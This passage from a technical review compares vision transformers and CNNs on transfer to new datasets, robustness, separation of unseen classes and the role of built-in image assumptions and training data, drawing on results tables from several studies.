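One result also depended on the choice of measure. Across all the copying runs, the ratio rose with the number of epochs (a correlation of 0.98). When Ponnock recalculated robustness as the distance from a fitted trend, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85. Networks trained for more epochs were more accurate on the shifted images, but by less than their gains in ID accuracy predicted. The comparisons at equal or nearly equal ID accuracy do not have this problem.

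The experiment is evidence against the idea that a ViT becomes more robust when its patches attend to more varied places. It can't show whether self-attention itself makes a network more robust than convolution, because all of its networks kept self-attention and none was a CNN. The attention-free CNNs built by Wang, Bai, Zhou and Xie are better evidence on that question.

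## Transfer to datasets with new classes

The evidence that CNNs transfer better is clearer for datasets with new classes than for altered versions of ImageNet. It comes mainly from Vishniakov and colleagues, whose ConvNeXt-B averaged 3.2 points more on the 19 VTAB tasks than a ViT-B/16 with the same ImageNet accuracy. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *ConvNets vs. Transformers* that transformers did better on most of the datasets they tested, but they mostly fine-tuned their networks instead of using linear probes, and their CNNs were older.

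### ConvNeXt and the ViT on VTAB

The table gives the linear-probe accuracies by VTAB group, including those of the CLIP-trained versions.

| Network | Natural (7 tasks) | Specialised (4 tasks) | Structured (8 tasks) | All 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 87.1% | 85.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 84.2% | 84.2% | 45.4% | 67.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 87.8% | 86.9% | 51.2% | 72.2% |
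| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 87.6% | 87.8% | 50.9% | 72.2% |

The supervised CNN leads by 2.9 points on the natural tasks, 0.8 on the specialised ones and 4.6 on the structured ones. The structured tasks, such as counting objects or judging distances, make up eight of the 19 tasks and account for about 60% of the overall gap. Neither network is good at them. The two are nearly level on the specialised tasks, which use satellite and medical images, so the CNN's lead doesn't simply grow as the images look less like ImageNet.

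CLIP training raised the ViT's average by 4.4 points and ConvNeXt's by 1.2, which closed the gap between them. A ViT-B/16 can therefore have features that work as well for linear probes as ConvNeXt-B's, so its architecture doesn't make the supervised ViT's deficit inevitable. CLIP training changed both the images and the training task, so these results don't show which change was responsible.

With only one family of networks on each side of the supervised comparison, the 3.2-point gap could also come from convolution or from other differences between the networks. Vishniakov and colleagues used published networks, so they could not control how many images each had seen during training. The ViT was trained with the DeiT III recipe and ConvNeXt with its own. ConvNeXt-B also gives a linear probe 1,024 features, while ViT-B/16 gives it 768. Both networks were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K,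 so the result may not hold for networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

### Other tests of the same networks

Vishniakov and colleagues also ran several tests that needed no further training. These tests all use ImageNet's classes, but the results may suggest how the features differ.

PUG-ImageNet consists of realistic computer-generated images of ImageNet classes, with controlled changes in pose, size, texture and other factors. Among the supervised networks, ConvNeXt-B labelled 32.2% of the images correctly and ViT-B/16 labelled 29.4%. The gap nearly closed at the next size up, where ConvNeXt scored 34.6% and the ViT 34.3%. At the largest size the ViT led by 36.9% to 35.6%, but it had almost twice as many weights as the ConvNeXt. Among the CLIP-trained networks, ConvNeXt led at all three sizes.

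The next test changed ordinary ImageNet photographs by moving the crop, enlarging the image before cropping it, or changing the resolution.

| Change to the image | ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ViT-B/16, supervised | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (224×224 pixels) | 85.5% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Crop moved by 100 pixels | 83.2% | 82.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
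| Enlarged 2 times | 78.3% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Enlarged 3 times | 68.5% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| Resolution of 112 pixels | 78.1% | 69.5% | 51.5% | 39.1% |
| Resolution of 640 pixels | 81.5% | 74.5% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

Moving the crop affected the two supervised networks almost equally, although a CNN might be expected to cope better with shifts because it applies the same filters everywhere. Enlarging the image hurt the ViT more. At three times the size, ConvNeXt lost 17 points and the ViT almost 31. Some loss is unavoidable because the crop then contains only the middle of the picture, but both networks saw the same crops.

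Convolution can't be the whole explanation for this tolerance. The CLIP-trained ViT tolerated enlargement slightly better than the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt, which failed almost completely at 640 pixels. The smallest supervised ConvNeXt also dropped to 21.1% at that resolution, while the next size up kept 80.6%.

Shape bias is the one property on which the supervised ViT looked better. It is measured by showing a network images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counting how often its answer follows the shape. The ViT followed the shape in 39.8% of its decisions and ConvNeXt in 33.3%. ConvNeXt still transferred better, although people rely mostly on shape and a strong shape bias might therefore suggest features that transfer well. The order was reversed in the largest CLIP-trained models, where ConvNeXt had a shape bias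 of 67.0% and the ViT had one of 58.5%.

The two supervised networks made similar mistakes on ImageNet. Vishniakov and colleagues used human annotations of 16 factors, such as unusual poses or blocked objects, to see which were associated with each network's errors. The networks differed noticeably on only two factors, style and objects blocked by a person. Their ImageNet errors would therefore have been little help in predicting the gap on VTAB.

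### Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking

Zhou and colleagues compared two wide ResNets with two ViTs and a Swin transformer. All five were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and had similar ImageNet accuracy, between 84.0% and 85.4%. The transformers ranked higher on average than the ResNets in 13 of 15 evaluations. These included recognising flowers, birds, indoor scenes, painting styles and COVID-19 in chest X-rays, as well as estimating depth in a scene and a person's age from a photograph. Five of the evaluations involved training each network on two tasks at once.

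The ResNets did better on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects that overlaps with ImageNet, and on a search for matching photographs of Oxford buildings. The search used the networks' features without further training, so fine-tuning may have mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating three of the classification tasks with linear probes. Each cell below gives the accuracy with a linear probe, then with fine-tuning.

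| Network | Weights | ImageNet | Bird species | Indoor scenes | Painting styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101x3 | 388M | 84.4% | 84.7% → 87.5% | 83.7% → 84.3% | 53.3% → 66.2% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 937M | 85.4% | 75.2% → 88.6% | 85.6% → 85.7% | 53.9% → 66.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86M | 84.0% | 79.5% → 88.3% | 81.8% → 85.1% | 47.3% → 67.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307M | 85.2% | 80.1% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 85.5% | 46.4% → 68.4% |
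| Swin-B | 88M | 85.2% | 87.1% → 89.9% | 86.3% → 87.6% | 54.2% → 71.0% |

Zhou and colleagues compared ResNet-101x3 and ViT-B/16, which are only 0.4 points apart on ImageNet. With linear probes, the ResNet led by 5.2 points on birds, 1.9 on indoor scenes and 6.0 on painting styles. After fine-tuning, the ViT led by 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2 points respectively. The networks and datasets were the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from the adaptation method. The ViT's weights were a good starting point for learning the new classes, but a linear classifier could not extract as much from its features as from the ResNet's.

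The fine-tuned ViT's leads are small enough that a different training setup might remove them. For the classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with one initial learning rate for every network, and Zhai and colleagues had gained 5.6 points on VTAB just by searching more widely for good settings. The ResNets were also very large for such small datasets. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this made them overfit, and the age-estimation results fit that suspicion. The larger ResNet was off by 4.7 years on average and the smaller one by 3.6, while the larger ViT was off by 4.5 and the smaller by 3.5. (The test set for this task had only five people in it.)

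### A larger comparison

In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared many publicly available networks in more than 1,500 training runs. Their tests covered classification, object detection, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object), image search and out-of-distribution data. They scored each network on each test by how many standard deviations it was above or below the average of all the networks, then combined these scores.

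ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining came first overall. SwinV2-B, a revised Swin transformer, was a close second. A CLIP-trained ViT-B was third, closely followed by a supervised ViT-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining.

On classification alone, however, SwinV2-B came first, the CLIP-trained ViT-B second and ConvNeXt-B third. This part of the comparison, which is the closest to VTAB, combined linear probes and fine-tuning on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, flowers, aircraft, satellite images and chest X-rays. ConvNeXt's overall win therefore depended heavily on the other kinds of task. To treat all the networks alike, Goldblum and colleagues also left out some design changes that help ViTs with object detection, which may have put the plain ViTs at a disadvantage on that task.

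The comparison also included networks with fewer than 30 million weights, many of them trained only on ImageNet-1K. A supervised ConvNeXt-T ranked first in this group, followed by a supervised SwinV2-T and then a ViT-S trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The supervised ViT-S ranked below all three. This ranking is better evidence about training on ImageNet-1K alone than the VTAB result, although the networks still had different training recipes.

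Goldblum and colleagues found that transformers gained more from fine-tuning than CNNs did, while CNNs did relatively well with frozen features. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern with older CNNs. The result was especially clear on detection and segmentation, where more than a linear layer is trained on top of the frozen features, so it can't be due only to the use of linear classifiers.

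The training method could matter much more than the architecture. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet-50s, one pretrained on ImageNet-1K with labels and the other pretrained on the same images without labels, using DINO. The DINO version scored 74.1% on aircraft models, compared with 55.3% for the supervised one, and 94.0% on flowers, compared with 86.5%. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.8 points.

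These rankings might not hold for larger networks. The transformers' scores correlated more strongly than the CNNs' with the amount of pretraining data (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.33) and with the number of weights (0.58 and 0.35). Goldblum and colleagues tested no network larger than ConvNeXt-B, apart from the encoder of an image generator.

### Why the results disagree

The choice between probing and fine-tuning explains much of the disagreement. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the plain ViTs mostly did worse than the ResNets with linear probes and took the lead only after fine-tuning. The supervised ViT also did worse than ConvNeXt with linear probes on VTAB. It's unknown whether that 3.2-point gap would remain after fine-tuning, because Vishniakov and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to tests that needed little or no training. Fine-tuning ConvNeXt-B and the DeiT III ViT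 on VTAB with the same search over settings would check this directly.

The choice of CNN probably matters too. The fine-tuned ViTs narrowly beat wide ResNets, and ConvNeXt is stronger than a ResNet of similar size. In the comparison by Goldblum and colleagues, which included fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-B was among the top three on classification, but the supervised ViT-B was not. This ranking combines both ways of adapting a network, however, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the newer CNN.

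The choice of transformer matters at least as much. Swin-B had the highest accuracy on all three of Zhou and colleagues' linear-probe tasks, ahead of both ResNets, and SwinV2-B came first on classification in the larger comparison. Swin also uses self-attention, so self-attention alone can't explain why plain ViTs do worse. Swin's local windows and progressively coarser grid make it more like a CNN, and plain ViTs may do worse partly because they lack a built-in preference for local structure.

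The choice of tasks seems to affect the size of the gap more than its direction. VTAB has many structured tasks, where the supervised ViT was furthest behind, while Zhou and colleagues had none among their linear probes. But their ViT-B/16 still did worse than ResNet-101x3 on birds, scenes and paintings, and the supervised ViT was 2.9 points behind on VTAB's natural images. The CNN doesn't always do better on unusual images. After fine-tuning, all three transformers beat both ResNets on paintings and chest X-rays.

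### Separating classes a network has never seen

Linear probes and fine-tuning both use labelled examples of the new classes. A stricter test is whether a network's features already group images of a new class together before anyone has told it what the classes are. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, developed a measure of this and tried it on Chinese calligraphy, where the task is to recognise the calligrapher. It works as follows:

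1. Fine-tune an ImageNet-trained network on the work of 15 calligraphers.
2. Give it images by five other calligraphers and record the features at each layer.
3. Sort each layer's features into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels.
4. Compare the clusters with the true calligraphers and keep the score of the best layer.

The score for a layer is the normalised mutual information between the clusters C and the true labels L:

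NMI(C, L) = 2 I(C; L) / (H(C) + H(L))

Here I(C; L) is how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label, and H is the entropy, or how uncertain the cluster or label is beforehand. The score is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match perfectly. The generalisation index g is the highest score of any layer.

Gerritz and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-100, with 15 classes for fine-tuning and five kinds of flower as the unseen classes. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) repeated both tests with six of the seven networks and added linear probes trained on the unseen classes at each layer. The table combines the calligraphy results from the first paper with the CIFAR-100 results from the second. Accuracy is measured on the 15 fine-tuning classes, and g and the probe on the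 five unseen classes.

| Network | Calligraphy accuracy | Calligraphy g | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 g | CIFAR-100 probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 99% | 0.63 | 95% | 0.15 | 80% |
| ViT-base | 98% | 0.70 | 97% | 0.26 | 90% |
| Swin | 98% | 0.62 | 95% | 0.04 | 67% |
| Pyramid ViT | 98% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.21 | 82% |
| CvT (a transformer with convolutions) | 99% | 0.67 | 95% | 0.15 | 80% |
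| PoolFormer (no attention) | 99% | 0.79 | 93% | 0.22 | 83% |

The plain ViT separated the unseen classes better than either CNN. On the flowers, its linear probe scored 10 points higher than ConvNeXt V2's, whereas the supervised ViT had been behind on VTAB's natural images. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of layer. Dyballa and colleagues found that the ViT separated unseen classes best in its early layers, using less than a third of the network, while Swin did so only at its final stage. An ordinary linear probe uses the features at the end of a network, so it can miss information in a ViT's earlier layers. The networks had also first been trained for 500 epochs on 15 other classes, which could have changed their last layers considerably.

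Neither CNNs nor transformers consistently ranked higher on these datasets. Swin had the lowest g on the flowers, although it had done very well in the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues. PoolFormer, which mixes information between patches by averaging, had the highest g on calligraphy.

Both papers conclude that accuracy poorly predicts how well a network separates unseen classes. The table alone is fairly weak evidence for this. All but one of the calligraphy accuracies are 98% or 99%, which are too similar to predict much. The CIFAR-100 accuracies vary more, and there PoolFormer had a higher g than three more accurate networks. The training curves are more convincing, because accuracy kept rising while g on the unseen classes often levelled off or fell.

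A network with a low g can still learn the new classes well. When Dyballa and colleagues repeated the calligraphy test, g was only 0.50 for ConvNeXt V2 and 0.68 for the ViT, but linear probes reached 96% and 97% accuracy. Both networks had the information needed to separate the classes, and a few hundred labelled images were enough to train a probe to use it. Each dataset had only five unseen classes, so g may also depend heavily on which classes are left out.

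Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, found that the product of a network's ImageNet accuracy and its feature diversity predicted performance on new datasets much better than accuracy alone. Feature diversity is low when many of a layer's weight vectors point in similar directions. They compared 40 networks trained with labels, without labels or with a combination of the two approaches. Across 14 new datasets, the product had a rank correlation with performance of 0.89 for linear probes and 0.93 for fine-tuning.

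Several of the 40 networks were variants of the same few originals, so they are not 40 independent cases. Still, the results are a reason not to expect two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy to transfer equally well, even if they have the same architecture.

### Microscope and infrared images

In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (September 2026), Graemer and Di Caprio tested how well vision transformers and CNNs distinguish eight cell lines in greyscale microscope images, which look very little like ImageNet images. An earlier study had found a large advantage for CNNs on the same collection, but it had not matched the networks' pretraining.

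Graemer and Di Caprio cut about 1.2 million single cells out of the images and made sure cells from one image never appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a network could have recognised the lighting or focus of an image instead of the cell. They fine-tuned every network with the same optimiser and augmentation, using three random seeds. The CNNs were two sizes of EfficientNet, a family designed to need little computation. EVA-02 is a newer kind of ViT.

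| Network | Weights | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy with pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 28M | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| ViT-S/8 | 22M | – | 91.3% |
| EVA-02 | 86M | – | 91.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86M | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22M | – | 90.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4M | – | 90.0% |

The best CNN and the best ViT were less than 0.1 points apart. Pretraining added 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B5 and 2.7 for ViT-B/16, so it did not help the ViT more than the CNN, although people often expect it to. Even the much smaller EfficientNet-B0, when pretrained, beat both of these networks without pretraining.

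Distillation also mattered more than the choice between a CNN and a ViT. Graemer and Di Caprio trained an EfficientNet-B0 to reproduce the averaged outputs of three EfficientNet-B5 networks, which raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 92.4%, higher than any single network in the table. With three EVA-02 networks as teachers, it reached 92.2%. The student was always a CNN, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small ViT would gain as much.

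Some smaller design choices had effects as large as the gaps between the networks. ViT-S/8, which uses 8×8 patches instead of 16×16, was 0.9 points more accurate than ViT-S/16 but needed about four times the computation. EVA-02 lost 0.5 points, more than its 0.3-point deficit to EfficientNet-B5, when Graemer and Di Caprio used its original fine-tuning recipe. That recipe changes the early layers more slowly than the later ones, and they suspected that the early layers needed to adapt to microscope images.

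The title's claim is well supported for this dataset, but the dataset is unusually large. With hundreds of thousands of training cells, a fine-tuned network can learn much of what its original features lack, so the differences found with linear probes on VTAB could be real but matter little here. EfficientNet-B5 also scored 0.9 points higher than ViT-B/16, the ViT whose pretraining was most like its own. This lead is uncertain because it is based on three seeds and the ViT's standard deviation was 0.5 points.

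A CNN's preference for local structure doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use that structure. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to detect prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue. The networks reached 83.9% accuracy on ordinary colour images of stained tissue, but only 76.4% on ten-channel infrared images. When the researchers converted the infrared images into artificial stained images, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images contained the necessary information.

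They then removed all spatial detail by averaging each image into a single set of channel values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the stained images but by less than half a point on the infrared images. The infrared networks had been relying almost entirely on the overall spectrum of the tissue, even though their filters were designed to pick up local patterns.

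## Missing built-in assumptions about images, and the amount of training data

The oldest explanation for ViTs' weaker results is that CNNs have useful built-in assumptions about images that ViTs must learn from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed it in the paper that introduced the ViT, and named two such assumptions, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that nearby pixels are related, so a filter only has to cover a small area. Translation equivariance means that when an object moves, the network's response moves with it and otherwise stays the same. Convolution builds both into every layer of a CNN. In a ViT, only the MLPs have both properties. Self-attention is global, and the position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours.

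A built-in assumption, or inductive bias, makes some solutions easier for a network to learn than others, so the network needs fewer examples if the assumption suits the data. According to this hypothesis, the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1K are too few for a ViT to learn the assumptions about images that are built into a CNN.

### A picture shifted by eight pixels

The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters that each cover 7×7 pixels in three colours, which makes 9,408 weights, and it applies them at 12,544 positions in every image. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into 196 patches and multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a 768×768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights. The ViT therefore has about 63 times as many first-layer weights to learn, and each image provides only 1/64 as many positions from which to learn them.

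If the picture moves 8 pixels to the right, the ResNet's first filters produce the same maps as before, shifted 4 cells to the right, because the filters move in steps of 2 pixels. The shift is 2 cells after max pooling and 1 cell in the 28×28 stage. Up to this point, the values in the shifted maps differ only near the edges of the picture. In the 14×14 stage the shift would be half a cell, so values elsewhere change too. A ResNet's translation equivariance is therefore only approximate in its later layers.

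Shifting an image 8 pixels to the right moves it by half a patch in the ViT. The left half of each patch now holds what was in the right half of the patch to its left, and the right half holds what was in its own left half. The network therefore multiplies each pixel by different weights, so the new patch vectors are generally not copies of the old ones. Nothing in the architecture makes the network treat the two sets of vectors as the same picture. A 16-pixel shift is easier to handle because each patch vector moves exactly one place along the grid, but the network then adds a different position code to it.

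Training can remove much of this handicap. Training images are usually cropped at random, so a ViT sees objects at many different offsets. When Vishniakov and colleagues moved the crop, a trained ViT lost only slightly more accuracy than ConvNeXt. ViTs also learn the layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together had similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column. Removing the codes lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in a test with five labelled images per ImageNet class. Codes designed for a two-dimensional grid did no better than the ordinary ones.

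### More pretraining data

To test how much data ViTs need, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained them on three collections and fine-tuned them on several datasets.

| Network | Pretraining data | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 77.9% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 84.0% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | JFT-300M | 84.2% | 91.9% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
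| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 76.5% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.2% | 93.4% | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M | 87.1% | 94.0% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

When trained on ImageNet-1K alone, the large ViT did worse on ImageNet than the base ViT, and both did worse than the BiT CNNs. With more training data, the large ViT overtook both the base ViT and the CNNs. This would be expected if ViTs have to learn more from data than CNNs do.

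On datasets with new classes, though, it isn't clear that ViTs benefit more than CNNs from more training data. When ImageNet-21K replaced ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 improved by 2.0 points more than Kolesnikov and colleagues' BiT network on ImageNet, but by 1.5 points less on CIFAR-100 and by about the same amount on flowers. The two studies used different network sizes and fine-tuning settings, so small differences in these gains mean little.

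The three collections also differ in their classes and labels, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the amount of data changed. They trained networks on random samples of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the full 300 million, then measured accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier and a few labelled images per class. With 9 million images, ViT-B/32, which uses 32×32 patches, did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence that the amount of data matters in itself. But all the networks used the same training settings for every sample size, and settings chosen for 300 million images may suit a ViT badly at 9 million.

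Better training recipes can make up for much of the missing data. With the DeiT III recipe, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K alone comes within a percentage point of the 84.0% accuracy that the original ViT-B/16 reached with ImageNet-21K. Whether a dataset is too small therefore depends on the training recipe, and a ViT needs less data today than one would conclude from the 2020 results.

### Local attention in the early layers

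If ViTs have to learn locality, researchers should be able to check whether they have. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across an image each attention head attends. For every patch, they weighted the distance in pixels to each other patch by the attention given to that other patch, then averaged the result over 5,000 images. A head that mostly uses neighbouring patches has a short average distance.

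In the lowest layers of ViT-L/16 and the even larger ViT-H/14, both pretrained on JFT-300M, some heads attended locally and others attended across the whole image. When trained only on ImageNet-1K, the same networks did not learn to attend locally in these layers and were also much less accurate. Raghu and colleagues concluded that using local information in early layers is probably important for good performance.

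The local heads seem to do similar work to a CNN's filters. Raghu and colleagues compared the output of different groups of heads in a ViT's first block with that of a ResNet's early layers. They used centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when two layers represent the same images as similar. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as heads attended over longer distances.

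However, the missing local heads may be a symptom of poor training rather than the cause of the low accuracy. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned to attend locally from ImageNet-1K alone, and pretraining on JFT hardly improved its accuracy. So ImageNet-1K can be large enough to teach locality. The failure to learn local attention appeared in networks with 307 million weights or more, while most comparisons with CNNs use ViTs of base size or smaller.

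Another result suggests that early layers need less data than later ones. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on parts of JFT and compared each layer with the same layer of a network trained on all of it. With 3% of the images, about 9 million, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the fully trained network. The higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger network. Nine million images is still about seven times the size of ImageNet-1K, so the lower layers could also be short of data when trained on ImageNet-1K. But extra data changed the later layers most, which is odd if ViTs mainly lack locality in their early layers.

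Pretraining data also affected the quality of the features in the middle of the network. With linear probes trained on ten images per ImageNet class, the middle layers of the large JFT-pretrained ViTs scored about 30 points higher than those of the same networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The difference in final accuracy after fine-tuning was much smaller, at 10.6 points for ViT-L/16 in the table above.

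### Replacing the patches with convolutions

A more direct test is to give a ViT some of the missing assumptions and see what changes. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) changed only the first step, replacing the 16×16 patch layer with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions. Most of these have a stride of 2, so the stack shrinks the image to the same 14×14 grid in several small steps. They removed one transformer block to keep the amount of computation the same. The remaining blocks still used global self-attention.

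They compared both versions with RegNetY, a CNN that is easy to train. They trained every network with the same augmentation, either for 400 epochs on ImageNet-1K or with pretraining on ImageNet-21K first. Their large ViTs have fewer blocks than the usual ViT-L.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet-1K only | ImageNet-21K first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base ViT with patches | 87M | 82.1% | 83.6% |
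| Base ViT with early convolutions | 82M | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 72M | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| Large ViT with patches | 178M | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Large ViT with early convolutions | 168M | 83.2% | 85.8% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 129M | 84.1% | 85.0% |

With ImageNet-1K alone, the CNNs ranked first at both sizes and the ordinary ViTs ranked last. The early convolutions closed a little over half of the gap. Image size may explain some of the remaining gap, because the ViTs used 224×224 pixels and the CNNs often used more. ImageNet-21K helped the ViTs more than the CNNs, as the hypothesis implies.

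One part of the result fits the hypothesis less well. If early convolutions only supplied what a ViT could otherwise learn from more data, their advantage should shrink clearly from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large. The advantage fell from 1.4 points to 0.9 at the large size, but it grew from 0.9 to 1.3 at the base size and from 1.0 to 1.8 for a small ViT that isn't in the table.

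Xiao and colleagues instead emphasised that the new first layers made the network easier to train. When they replaced the AdamW optimiser with SGD, the ordinary ViT dropped by up to 10 points, but the larger networks with early convolutions dropped by less than 0.2 points on longer schedules. They also trained 64 copies of each network using SGD with random learning rates and weight decay. About 60% of the base ViTs with early convolutions came within 4 points of the best result, compared with fewer than 20% of the ordinary ones, and most of the ordinary ones failed to train.

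A few convolutions therefore help a ViT, but locality may not be the only reason. The new layers also shrink the image more gradually and add batch normalisation and ReLU. Liu and colleagues found that giving a ResNet-style CNN a first layer of 4×4 patches left its accuracy almost unchanged, so patches aren't harmful in every network.

### Overfitting and long-range attention

The usual reasoning behind the hypothesis is that a ViT is too flexible, so it overfits a small dataset by fitting details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Park and Kim (2022) disputed this in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, arguing that the ViT fits even the training data poorly. An overfitted network should have a low training loss and a high test error. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, their small ViT had both a higher training loss and a higher test error than a comparable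 ResNet. When they trained the ViT on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, its training loss rose along with its test error, even with only 2% of the images.

Park and Kim's result appears to contradict Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who reported that ViTs overfit more than ResNets on small samples of JFT. Augmentation could explain the difference. Park and Kim used strong DeiT-style augmentation, which makes training images hard to memorise by constantly changing them, and they credited it with preventing overfitting. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately added no extra regularisation when training on their small samples. A ViT may therefore overfit with little augmentation or regularisation and underfit with a lot.

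Park and Kim also reported a comparison that fits their argument poorly. A ViT-S fitted the training data better than a ResNet-18 (training loss of 2.17 against 2.31) but did worse on new images (test error of 30.4% against 22.0%). They accepted that convolution has some regularising effect, but attributed most of the CNN's advantage to its division into stages with progressively coarser maps. PiT, a ViT with such stages, had a test error of 24.1% at about the same training loss as the ResNet. The stages may also help explain why Swin, which has similar ones, transferred so well in the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues.

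Park and Kim then tested whether a ViT needs long-range attention. They divided each CIFAR-100 image into an 8×8 grid of patches and trained three versions of the network. Each patch could attend to the whole grid in one version, and only to the 5×5 or 3×3 patches around it in the other two. Both local versions had lower training loss and test error than the global one. The 5×5 version had the lowest training loss and about the same test error as the 3×3 version.

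This result supports the claim that locality is useful, but for a different reason. The restriction helped the network fit its training data, which Park and Kim attributed to a better-shaped training loss. They concluded that self-attention is useful because it adapts its weights to each image, and that its long range is more of a hindrance. But CIFAR-100 images are only 32×32 pixels, so the test doesn't show whether long-range attention is equally unhelpful for ImageNet photographs.

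Park and Kim also replaced some of a ResNet's convolutions with local self-attention, mainly at the ends of its stages. This hybrid beat the CNNs on the small CIFAR-100 dataset, so self-attention can work well with little data if the rest of the network supplies the local structure.

### Networks trained from scratch on other tasks

Comparisons without pretraining should show the effect of built-in assumptions most clearly, but recent ones have produced conflicting results. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested whether networks recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, a network might see red squares and blue circles during training, and then have to name the colour and shape of a red circle.

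The experiments used coloured handwritten digits, with ten digits and ten colours, and abstract shapes called FunnySprites, with 14 shapes and 14 colours. Each network trained on 60,000 images. ResNet-50 and the ViT both reached 99.7% accuracy on combinations of shape and colour they had seen, so a difference on new combinations can't be due to different accuracy on the seen ones.

| Dataset | Colours seen with each digit or shape | ResNet-50, new combinations | ViT, new combinations |
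| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Uselis and colleagues wrote that the ResNet was consistently better, but the ViT scored 5 points higher when the training combinations were scarcest, which is where one would expect built-in assumptions to help most. The ResNet's 14-point lead on FunnySprites is substantial, and they had tuned the ViT by trying many patch sizes, depths, widths and learning rates. They picked each network's best checkpoint by its score on the test combinations, which biases both networks' scores upward. Three comparisons on simple artificial images are too few to establish a general advantage for either architecture.

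In the same study, a ViT trained on 120,000 FunnySprites images instead of 60,000, with the same share of combinations, scored only 57.3%. In their main experiments, which used ResNet-50, Uselis and colleagues found that more images of the same combinations didn't help, but a greater variety of combinations did. ImageNet-21K and JFT-300M have more classes than ImageNet-1K as well as more images, so part of their benefit to ViTs may come from variety.

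Mallak and Maalouf (2026) found in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* that a ViT generalised better than a CNN in a driving simulator. They trained networks to steer from camera images, using 14 recorded drives on a rural road on dry summer days. They then changed up to three conditions at once, such as the season, the weather, the time of day or a move to the city. Both networks completed every test drive under the original conditions. Under changed conditions, without any external pretraining, the ViT succeeded 57.2% of the time and the CNN 40.4%. With one change, the success rates were 63.3% for the ViT and 40.9% for the CNN, and with three changes they were 49.4% and 39.2%.

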